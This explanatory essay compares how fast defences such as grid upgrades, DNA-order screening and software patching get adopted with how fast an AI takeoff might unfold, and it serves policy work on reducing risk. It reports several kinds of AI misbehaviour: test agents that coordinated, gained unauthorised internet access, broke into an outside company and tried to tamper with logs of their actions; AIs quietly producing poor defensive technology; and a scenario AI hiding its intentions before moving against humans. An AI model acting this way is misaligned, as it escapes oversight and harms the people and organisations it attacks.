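# Adoption lags for defensive measures compared with the speed of AI takeoff

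## Hardening, takeoff and the question of timing

The adoption lag of a defensive measure is the time from when people can first use it to when it covers enough of its targets to work. For screening synthetic DNA orders, patching software and upgrading power grids, that lag has usually been years and sometimes decades. Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems go from roughly human-level ability at AI research to abilities far beyond those of any human organisation, and some forecasts put it at only months.

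The speed of defensive adoption relative to AI takeoff matters particularly because of the AI takeover scenario, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers never intended, improves quickly, becomes too capable for anyone to stop and takes control away from people. Better defences in the rest of society might prevent a takeover or make it harder, provided they are in place in time.

### The takeover scenario

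AI companies already hand much of their research work to AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that begins when those systems can do nearly all of that work. AI systems add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. The loop can run quickly in software because a company can use an improved model almost at once, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. If the loop compresses years of progress into months or less, Chan and colleagues call it an intelligence explosion.

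Chan and colleagues also estimate how big the automated workforce could be. By their estimate, OpenAI alone has enough computing capacity to generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments in which language models produce text). On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily capacity by the tokens per run gives about 20 million researchers, with a margin of error of a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's do. It also leaves out the computing power these researchers would need for their experiments, which is one of several frictions that could slow or stall the loop.

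Rapid progress threatens human control only if the resulting systems work against people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts, calls a system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Misalignment can come from training data with too little variety. The report describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in place.

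According to the report, loss of control requires a system with the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the access and opportunity. Experts disagree about how likely this combination is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others argue that the capabilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch the behaviour in time. In February the report also judged that agents could not yet operate on their own for as long as such scenarios require. Later events have cast some doubt on that judgement. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on roughly 1,200 AI agents that were isolated from one another. They report that agents from this group coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models) and tried to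 tamper with the records of what they had done. The incident fell far short of a takeover, but it shows that agents can leave their assigned environment and attack an outside organisation.

To go from an incident of that size to a takeover, an AI would need what the literature calls a decisive strategic advantage. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of the term: technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it [the AI] to achieve complete world domination". That paper describes a sequence in which people build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, takeoff follows, and the resulting system gains the advantage and uses it to cause a catastrophe. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines the term in a more testable way, as having an effective countermeasure to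 every move that opponents could make.

Both versions compare the AI system with its surroundings. EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. The threshold therefore depends on the world's defences, and a society can raise it, at least in principle, by closing more of its weak points. A disaster doesn't require decisive advantage, since an attack that wrecked both civilisation and the attacking system would be catastrophic without leaving anyone in charge.

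Accounts of AI takeoff often combine recursive self-improvement, in which a particular system repeatedly improves itself, with concentrated takeoff, which leaves one actor far more capable than everyone else. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by Joseph Carlsmith, distinguishes the two. Takeoff could be fast and still leave several developers with similar capabilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, discusses the danger of concentrated takeoff. States might race to automate AI research to gain a lasting monopoly, and the AIs themselves might end up the winners.

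It is also uncertain whether better software would lead to power over the physical world. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, notes that even Anthropic does not expect recursive improvement alone to immediately change industrial production, markets or the organisation of society. By contrast, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario in which a system reaches superintelligence within weeks and then carries out worldwide attacks in hours, while officials need days or weeks just to understand the threat and coordinate. Both are descriptions of what could happen, and the second is not based on any observed case.

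### What hardening does to an attacker

The word hardening comes from computer security. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) quotes a narrow definition from the US standards agency NIST, under which hardening eliminates a means of attack by patching vulnerabilities and turning off unneeded services. OpenSSF also counts measures that reduce a risk without eliminating it. MITRE's *Harden*, an entry in a catalogue of cyber defences, defines hardening as making break-ins more expensive, generally before a system goes into operation. This definition is the easiest to extend beyond computers. In its broad sense, hardening means making society's systems, including power supply, biology and public institutions, more difficult to attack or quicker to recover.

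Suppose a program on a server has a flaw that lets an outsider run commands, and the server's owner installs a patch. A criminal who relied on a ready-made tool for that flaw now has to find a server that hasn't been patched. An AI system that can find new flaws by itself loses less, because it can search for another way in, though the search takes time and computing power. Secure servers would also limit where such a system could spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the ability to copy oneself onto new hardware among the capabilities relevant to loss of control, and a system could not copy itself to servers it can't break into.

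Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send in. Those that screen orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check who is buying. Screening can deny a key ingredient to someone who lacks the skill to make it, and it delays a skilled group, which has to find a less careful supplier or assemble the sequence another way. Until an AI system controls laboratory equipment, it must get a person or a company to produce the molecule, so its plan faces the same screening as a human attacker's.

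Large transformers change the voltage of electricity on its way from power stations to cities. Manufacturers build the biggest ones to order, so a replacement can take many months to arrive. Keeping a spare does not stop an attacker from destroying a transformer, but it prevents a long blackout and its effects on hospitals, water supply and government. A blackout's value to an AI attacker is less clear than its value to a human one, because the data centres that run AI systems need electricity too.

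These hardening measures change the world in which an attacker operates. Alignment research tries to give the AI system the goals its developers intended, and if that research succeeded completely, there would be no misaligned attacker to defend against. Slowing development changes when dangerous capabilities appear. The three approaches can support one another, especially slowing and hardening, because a slower takeoff leaves more time to install defences. Chan and colleagues therefore ask governments both to find ways to pace automated AI research and to prepare early to adapt to its effects.

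### Societal adaptation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed account of measures that work on the world rather than on the AI. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm to society from an AI capability, holding fixed what the AI can do and who has it. It calls measures that change the capability or its spread, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or restricting access to it, capability-modifying interventions. Climate policy has the same split between cutting emissions and adaptations such as sea walls, and the paper cites an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

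They trace harm through a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm occurs, and wider impact follows. Adaptation can act on each of the last three steps. Avoidance makes the dangerous use more difficult or costly, defence prevents the initial harm, and remedy limits the wider impact. To protect itself from criminals who write deceptive emails with AI, a company could hide its staff's contact details (avoidance), train staff to spot such emails (defence) and keep some false documents on its servers so that a thief cannot trust what was stolen (remedy). DNA screening is mostly avoidance, since it withholds a resource. The patched server is an example of defence, and the spare transformer is an example of remedy.

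Avoidance also includes the threat of punishment, which would work less well against an AI attacker than a human one because courts and prisons have little power over software. Against a misaligned system, avoidance would depend almost entirely on denying it resources and access.

Bernardi and colleagues wrote their framework for threats such as election manipulation, terrorist cyberattacks on infrastructure, and a gradual loss of control as institutions hand decisions to AI, not for sudden takeover. One of their main arguments for adaptation is that training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, so controlling a few developers stops being enough. GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. This argument bears more on misuse by many small actors than on takeover,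 where the dangerous system may be the newest model inside a single company. Their point that safeguards on models can fail, or that someone can steal the model, applies to both misuse and takeover.

The framework also overlaps with alignment. Bernardi and colleagues list heavy investment in making AI systems act as people wish among the defences against gradual loss of control. For questions of timing, it helps to treat alignment separately, because alignment research happens in a few laboratories, while hardening has to reach millions of machines, thousands of firms and many governments.

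Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to adapt. They describe adaptation as a cycle in which society assesses risks, chooses responses, puts them into practice and checks whether they worked. Each cycle takes time even when the facts are not in dispute. For example, measures against smoking took decades after its consequences were widely understood. They add that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some damage may be permanent if a harmful process runs unchecked even temporarily.

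### Two durations

The comparison at issue is between an adoption lag and a takeoff window. The window is the time between clear evidence that takeoff is near or under way and the point after which no newly deployed defence could change the outcome. Write *L* for the lag of a measure that already exists and *W* for the window. If society starts installing the measure only when the evidence is clear, the measure arrives in time when *L* is shorter than *W*. If it starts earlier, by a head start *s*, the condition becomes

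*L* < *s* + *W*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a measure needs six years to reach enough of its targets and that the window lasts six months. Work on the measure has to begin at least five and a half years before anyone has clear evidence of takeoff. If the lag is only four months, there is no need to start early. Emergency programmes try to shorten *L*, while early preparation lengthens *s*. A slowdown in AI development lengthens *W* if it comes during the window and *s* if it comes before.

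The end of the window is the hardest of these points to place. It need not come when an AI system becomes superhuman. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, a misaligned AI delays moving against humans. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, it could do so as early as 2030, after automating enough of the economy to survive without them. A defence installed during the delay might still help, unless the AI has by then become involved in building it.

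The lag *L* differs between domains, so a single answer for "hardening" as a whole would mislead. Chan and colleagues separate domains by how much defence depends on the physical world. In cybersecurity, they think attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI systems, although they concede that human organisations can slow the defenders even there. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine and give it to one recipient at a time. Chan and colleagues expect legal, institutional and physical safeguards to come too late if preparation starts only after the dangerous capabilities have arrived.

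Measures also differ in how much coverage (the share of relevant systems or actors that have the measure working) they need before they do any good. A hospital with its own generator is better off whatever other hospitals do. DNA screening protects poorly while even one capable supplier fills orders unchecked, because an attacker needs only that one. The lag for a screening rule can therefore depend on when the last few suppliers adopt it.

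*W* may also vary by domain. Chan and colleagues consider it possible that AI systems will become superhuman in narrow fields such as cybersecurity or mathematics long before they do so generally, which would give society more time overall. But cybersecurity, the most exposed field, would then be among the first to face superhuman systems.

Defenders would also have AI. Bernardi and colleagues recommend using the most advanced systems for defence, because widely available ones lag behind them. That advantage holds against criminals using older models, but in a takeover the attacker is itself the most advanced system, or close to it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that a world with such powerful technology would have far stronger defences than today's. In the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, one commenter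 replied that if a single defensive technology stood in the way of a takeover, the AIs asked to produce it could fail to do so or produce a poor version.

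## How long the takeoff window might be

The takeoff window *W* opens only when strong evidence reaches the people who could act on it. Evidence that stays inside one AI company doesn't open the window for a government or a power utility. New defences may also become useless long before an AI system reaches its peak abilities, for example if it has already copied itself to places where nobody can find it.

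### Warning and takeoff

*W* is the sum of a warning period and a stretch of the takeoff itself:

*W* = *P* + *T*.

The window is the sum of *P*, the time from strong evidence to the start of takeoff, and *T*, the time from the start of takeoff to the last moment when action would still help. If the evidence arrives a year before takeoff and the takeoff leaves six months in which to act, the window is eighteen months long. If people outside the company first notice two months into the same takeoff, *P* is minus two months and the window is four months long.

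People often confuse the length of takeoff, *T*, with the length of the window. A forecast that takeoff will last six months is only about *T*, and a forecast that it will begin in 2029 is about neither. The years before 2029 count toward the window only once the evidence becomes strong. The time before that is the head start *s*, which helps only those who prepare on weaker evidence.

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this would be an extraordinary boom, since output takes about 23 years to double at 3% growth. Governments would see it in ordinary economic statistics years before the fastest phase. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), Christiano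 now sees a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Economic statistics would give poor warning of a takeoff confined to software, and even measurements of AI progress might not reveal it in time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the ratio of the strength of the feedback from AI into AI research to the rate at which further progress gets harder. Once the ratio passes 1, the effects of each improvement compound over later development cycles. A company can cross that threshold before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can also be rapid below it.

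### The growth law

In a software-driven takeoff, AI systems improve the programs and training methods of their successors while the stock of chips stays much the same. Many models of this process start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for innovation in general. Applied to AI, it reads

growth rate of *A* = θ · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β).

*A* is software efficiency, the amount of AI work a given number of chips can do. *R* is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, while at lower values researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises. The ratio *r* = λ/β summarises the returns to research.

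While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), and each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If *r* is above 1, the extra researchers outweigh the growing difficulty and the doublings get shorter. If *r* is below 1, the doublings get longer and growth slows.

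The table takes λ = 1 and a first doubling of three months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 11 days | 13 months |
| 1 | 1 | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 43 months | 160 months |

At *r* = 1.5, the first five doublings take ten months and the next five take about three. A government that waited ten months to be sure would have about a quarter of the takeoff's total time left.

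The table assumes that computing power is fixed, that AI systems have completely automated the research, and that the first doubling takes three months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms has tripled every year, or doubled about every seven and a half months. A three-month doubling therefore assumes that automation has already made software progress two and a half times faster. If the first doubling instead took place at the recent pace, ten doublings at *r* = 1.5 would take about 33 months.

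No one knows how many doublings separate human-level research ability from overwhelming capability. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that models of this kind describe a labour explosion, meaning they include growth in the number of AI researchers but leave out any gain in how clever each one is. He therefore regards them as something of a lower bound.

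Ord's main objection is that the growth law treats improvement as continuous, whereas companies design, train and test new systems in cycles. He calls the time it takes to go once round the loop the generation time. When *r* is above 1, efficiency under this law reaches infinity in a finite time (about fourteen and a half months in the top row of the table). Ord proves that this can happen only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, and he thinks it highly unlikely that companies could shorten it indefinitely.

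A minimum generation time doesn't rule out a very fast takeoff, because each cycle could bring a larger gain than the one before. It would make the takeoff come in a few big jumps. Ord warns that bigger jumps from one model to the next would leave society no chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. (Ord also uses the letter *r* differently, for 1 + λ − β. Both versions have their threshold at 1, but the 1.5 in the table is about 1.33 in his notation.)

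### Estimates of the speed

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has done much of the work on software takeoffs. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Tom Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes the software loop from two others that are slower because they run through chips. In a companion paper from 2025, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden ran a version of the growth law with a range of guesses for *r*, for the initial speed-up from automation and for how far software can improve before it reaches physical limits. They estimated a roughly 60% chance that the software loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

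The 2025 *Takeoff Forecast* from *AI 2027* used a different method. It estimated how long human researchers would need for each step from a superhuman programmer to superintelligence, then divided each time by the speed-up that AI systems would provide at that step. The total was about a year. Both estimates depend heavily on judgement about systems that nobody has built.

A September 2026 paper by Chan, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues estimates *r* from historical data on three areas of AI research. Its central estimates are about 1.2 to 1.9, according to the Chinese financial journalist 董 in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. If returns stayed that high after full automation, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year of today's progress would then take about five weeks. The top row of the table is similar, with progress reaching ten times its starting pace after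 thirteen months.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate a lower *r* of 1 by dividing the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency (threefold) by the yearly growth of research effort (also about threefold, based on staff numbers and chips). In the table, an *r* of 1 corresponds to 30 months and an *r* of 1.2 to 19. Even their estimate could be too high. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency hasn't kept pace, *r* is below 1.

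Full automation hasn't happened yet, so Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more staff or chips. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They calculate that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Over roughly that period, the productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported rose from about nothing to fourfold. That works out at 9% a point, about 60% of the 15% needed. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

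This doesn't reassure them about the near future, because the gain per point appears to be rising. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) researchers who worked on it call the calibration very loose and write that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. In forecasts collected in 2025 by METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power (chips combined with better software) would triple in speed by 2029. The median among forecasters with strong track records was 8%.

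### What AI companies report

The most direct evidence of current speed comes from the AI companies. According to Anthropic's index of research automation, which Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems completed 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI, which describes its systems as having reached the level of a "research intern", reported in September that they routinely complete tasks that would take its staff days.

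Spending has risen as well. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) shows that the company's median researcher spent close to nothing on coding agents in February, about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day by late August. Willison guesses that the jump began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

These figures show that researchers are handing over more work to AI, but AI progress may not be speeding up by a similar amount. If AI systems did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, since AI systems also do work nobody would otherwise have attempted, or smaller, since people have to check the results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from May 2026 in which technical workers put their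 own productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times. They also cite a test of research decisions in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. Choosing the better next step matters more for a takeoff than writing code, but the test covered only separate decisions, which is much less than running a research programme.

### The dispute over fast takeoff

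Observers draw opposite conclusions from the same trend. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop in July 2025. The workshop's report contrasts those who expect full automation and rapid acceleration with others who see AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case against a fast takeoff in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI affects the world mainly when people deploy it, so faster research doesn't directly speed up its impact. In their survey of about 50 uses of prediction software, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, most systems still used decades-old statistical methods. They think safety concerns explain much of this slow adoption. For example, one tool for detecting sepsis did well in its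 maker's tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument is that learning about the real world takes time. A game-playing program can practise against itself and surpass every human within hours, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades, because each round of learning depended on safely putting a slightly better car on the road. Drug testing and economic policy face similar limits. They also doubt that more research output means more progress, since crowded fields tend to entrench established ideas. They expect automation to increase gradually, without a single moment when recursive self-improvement begins.

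*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, predicts that AI will enter a self-improvement loop within 2 to 10 years. It argues that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption. In one study, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without their hospitals having decided to adopt it. The self-improvement loop requires adoption only by the AI companies, which are lightly regulated and quick to use their own tools. The paper attributes the slow progress of self-driving cars to how inefficiently current systems learn, not to a fixed limit, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It agrees that there will be no sudden break, but adds that continuous progress can still be very fast.

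The reply about adoption is convincing for a takeover that begins inside an AI company, because a misaligned system there doesn't have to wait for hospitals or courts to trust it. The driving example is weaker, because it shows that fast learning is possible but not when AI systems will manage it. Slow adoption also hurts defenders, since the utilities, hospitals and public agencies that need better protection are among the cautious organisations Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

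Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility of a growth spurt, a real acceleration that stalls. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use half the computing power at the start, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need none, overall efficiency would only double. Some components also have low ceilings, and one that already runs at 50% of its maximum can improve at most twofold. The researchers also think it likely that AI will get better at narrow tasks with checkable answers, such as optimising code, before it improves at messier work. A government would have trouble telling the early months of a spurt from the start of a takeoff.

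### Proposals to gain time

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Chan and colleagues list specific measures that governments could take, such as a speed limit on the growth of capabilities. In the table's *r* = 1.5 case, a rule that no doubling may take less than three months would lengthen the takeoff from 13 months to 30. A defence that takes two years to install could then be in place before the takeoff ends. Ord mentions similar options, including compulsory pauses when systems reach set levels of ability and bans on certain kinds of self-improvement.

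Other proposals from Chan and colleagues would lengthen the warning period. They want the leading AI companies to have auditors inside and to report how much research they have automated and how fast their systems are improving. Cunningham and colleagues ask for some of the same data, including how each company divides its research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. These figures would let outsiders estimate the strength of the loop before its effects became obvious, and could also show when a spurt was about to stall.

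Public resistance may slow AI even without a plan to slow it. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Fewer data centres would slow the growth of computing power, but a takeoff driven by software could continue on chips companies already own.

A speed limit also requires an agreed measure of capability and some way to check compliance. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend developing verification tools in advance, along with international agreements under which countries could slow down without fear of falling behind. A company that slowed down alone might lose its lead, and its fastest rival would then determine how long the window lasted.

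## What an adoption lag consists of, with power grids as the example

A defence has to get through several stages before it protects anyone, and different people control each of them. The lag starts when a usable measure exists, which depends on engineers and manufacturers. A company's board, a regulator or a legislature then has to decide to buy or require it. Suppliers have to produce it and crews have to install it. Coverage then has to reach the level at which the measure works, which depends on the slowest owners. After that, owners have to maintain and update it, because equipment wears out and threats change.

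The stages can overlap. A utility can order equipment while a regulator is still drafting the rule that will require it, if the utility accepts the risk that the final rule will require something else. But work on one stage does little to speed up another. Expanding a factory doesn't help if no one has decided to buy its products, and a strict rule doesn't by itself get transformers built. Both problems have occurred in American power grids.

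### The S-shaped curve

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again as it nears its limit. The economist Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, measured this for American farmers' switch to a higher-yielding kind of seed. He fitted an S-shaped curve, the logistic, to the figures for each state and for smaller districts. If everyone adopts in the end, the curve is

p(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t−t₀))).

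Here p(t) is the share of adopters at time *t*, t₀ is the date when half have adopted, and *k* sets the speed. Solving for the date at which coverage reaches *p* gives

t = t₀ + (1/k) · ln(p/(1−p)).

At 90% coverage the logarithm is about 2.2, and at 10% it is about −2.2. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes about 4.4/k.

If *k* is 0.5 a year and a defensive measure reaches 10% coverage at the start of 2027, it would reach half of its targets in mid-2031 and 90% in late 2035, 8.8 years after it reached 10%. Getting from 90% to 99% would take another 4.8 years, until the second half of 2040. In this last stretch, the long tail, nine points of coverage take more than half as long as the 80 points before them. A measure that works at 50% coverage would be ready about nine years before one that needs 99%.

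Farmers adopted hybrid corn at about these speeds. A later summary, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960), measures speed on the same scale as *k*, where 1 means four years from 12% to 88% adoption and 0.5 means eight years. Farmers in and around Iowa were the fastest and those in parts of the Southeast among the slowest, and Griliches explained much of the difference by how much extra profit the new seed brought. *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), by the sociologist Everett Rogers, focused on the adopters themselves and sorted them from "innovators" to "laggards", the last 16%. Griliches accepted that personality and education may affect which farmer goes first, but he found that profit better explained the differences between regions. Many defences earn their buyers little, which would tend to slow their adoption.

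Griliches also treated the starting date and final level of adoption separately from its speed. Farmers in some parts of Iowa were planting a tenth of their corn with hybrid seed by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that share until after 1948. Breeders had to develop suitable hybrids for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s, so he warned against blaming southern farmers for being slow. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, adoption levelled off at 30% to 60% because the seed wasn't profitable on poorer land. A defensive measure that levelled off in that range would never reach 90% coverage, however early adoption began.

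The curve fits best when many buyers decide for themselves and suppliers can keep up with demand. If production is the limit, coverage grows in closer to a straight line. Distribution transformers, the small units that lower the voltage for homes and shops, are an example. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (2026), the United States has 60 to 80 million of them, and utilities add or replace between 1.4 and 2.4 million a year. Even if every new unit had built-in protection starting tomorrow, replacing them all would take at least 25 years.

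### How an early start makes up for a long lag

The earlier condition, that *L* must be shorter than *s* + *W*, is easier to apply with dates. If work on a measure starts on date *D* and the takeoff window closes on date *E*, the measure arrives in time when

*D* + *L* ≤ *E*.

Nobody knows *E*, and *L* can be hard to change, but *D* is a choice.

Suppose the window closes at the end of 2029 and a transformer takes three years to deliver. A utility that orders a spare at the start of 2027 receives it just as the window closes, too late to move it into place. If the utility had ordered a year earlier, it would have had a year to do that.

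*L* includes only the stages that remain when the evidence of takeoff arrives. If a regulator has already written a rule and engineers have agreed on a design by then, the lag is only the time it takes to make and install the equipment. Drafting rules and designs costs far less than buying hardware, so a government can do it in advance even if it thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely.

### Solar storms and 31 years of rule-making

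A geomagnetic disturbance occurs when charged particles ejected by the sun disturb the Earth's magnetic field. The changing field drives currents through long transmission lines and into transformers. According to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Reliability Standard on Geomagnetic Disturbances* (2014), these currents can overheat parts of a transformer and use up the reactive power that keeps the grid's voltage stable. APPrO's *FERC addresses risks of geomagnetic disturbance* reports that a severe storm shut down the Hydro-Québec grid on 13 March 1989. Without waiting for a regulator, Hydro-Québec changed the settings of its protective equipment and strengthened its lines.

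The United States took much longer. For the first 16 years no federal agency could have imposed a reliability rule, because Congress created that power only in 2005. It gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) authority over reliability standards. According to a 2014 FERC order, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops the standards and FERC reviews and approves them.

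FERC ordered NERC to develop standards for solar storms in May 2013, 24 years after the blackout. NERC's first standard requires operating plans and procedures for a storm, which needed little new equipment. FERC approved it in June 2014.

The planning standard took longer. FERC (2016) approved it in September 2016, more than three years after its original order. Grid owners have to assess how their systems would cope with a reference storm and, if the result is too poor, plan fixes, such as installing or modifying equipment. In the same decision, FERC gave NERC 18 months to revise the definition of the reference storm (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Approves Transmission GMD Reliability Standard*, 2016). It also confirmed that companies could recover prudent compliance costs, which removed one reason not to spend the money.

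A revised standard followed in November 2018. According to FERC, it gives owners one year to complete a plan, then two years to carry it out, or four for hardware. FERC approved another version in March 2020, according to Balch & Bingham's *FERC Approves Reliability standard TPL-007-4* (2020).

A company that finished its assessment on the day of that approval would have had until about 2025 to install new hardware, 36 years after the Quebec blackout. The rules took up 31 of those years, of which 24 passed before anyone was ordered to write them and seven went to the rule-making itself.

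### The Texas freezes of 2011 and 2021

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). In February 2011 a cold spell froze instruments, pipes and valves at power stations across the state, and ERCOT had to cut off about 4,000 megawatts of demand in rolling blackouts. FERC and NERC staff published a report on their inquiry that August. It recommended that generators protect their plants against the cold, and noted that Texas had received much the same advice after a freeze in 1989. NERC then issued a voluntary guideline, but no mandatory federal standard followed for another ten years.

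In February 2021 a longer and colder storm hit. ERCOT ordered cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts, more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and the state later counted 246 deaths. This time the decisions came quickly. Texas had a new law by June, and in October the state's utility regulator adopted a rule that gave power companies until 1 December, less than ten months after the storm, to carry out a first set of winter measures.

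Federal rules moved more slowly. NERC had started drafting FERC's first cold-weather standards before the storm. FERC approved them in August 2021, and they took effect in April 2023. FERC approved a stricter standard on protecting generating units from freezing in February 2023, and approved revisions in 2024 and 2025.

Insulation, pipe heaters and windbreaks were available in 2011, and power stations in colder states used them routinely. The ten years after that year's freeze were therefore spent almost entirely on deciding to require them. ERCOT ordered no blackouts during a hard freeze in Texas in December 2022, but that freeze was shorter than the 2021 storm, so it was a weaker test of the new rules.

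### The wait for a transformer

A utility that wants a spare large transformer can order one as soon as it has the money, with little delay from rules, but it then has to wait for delivery. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by NIAC, a US government advisory council, cites figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that put the average wait at around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. Large units took between 80 and 210 weeks.

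The waits have lengthened again since then. In the second quarter of 2025, the average wait was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up transformers, which connect power stations to the transmission network, according to the National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*. By the first quarter of 2026, the wait for step-up units had passed 160 weeks, or more than three years, according to ColoradoBiz.

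Other estimates differ. The International Energy Agency (IEA) surveyed industry leaders and found waits of up to four years for large power transformers, twice as long as in 2021, according to NS Energy's *Bottlenecks threaten power grid upgrades*. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives lower figures of over 12 months for most units and over 24 months for the largest. Rystad also thinks supply constraints are beginning to ease, according to Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*. The estimates cover different sizes and markets, so they aren't strictly comparable. But even 24 months is nearly twice as long as the 13-month takeoff that the growth law gives for *r* = 1.5.

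One cause of the delay is that transformers are built to order. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026), a US Department of Energy presentation, gives an average of about 1.3 units per design. Factories therefore can't make long runs of one model, and a spare bought for one site may not fit another. The corn breeders had a similar problem, since they had to develop a separate product for each locality. The largest transformers also weigh about 400 tons, which makes them difficult to move.

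Expanding the factories has its own lag. In pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026), an executive at Hitachi Energy, the world's biggest transformer maker, says that getting the manufacturing equipment alone can take two to four years. New engineers also need time to learn to design custom units. Transformer cores need a special kind of steel, and only one American company makes it.

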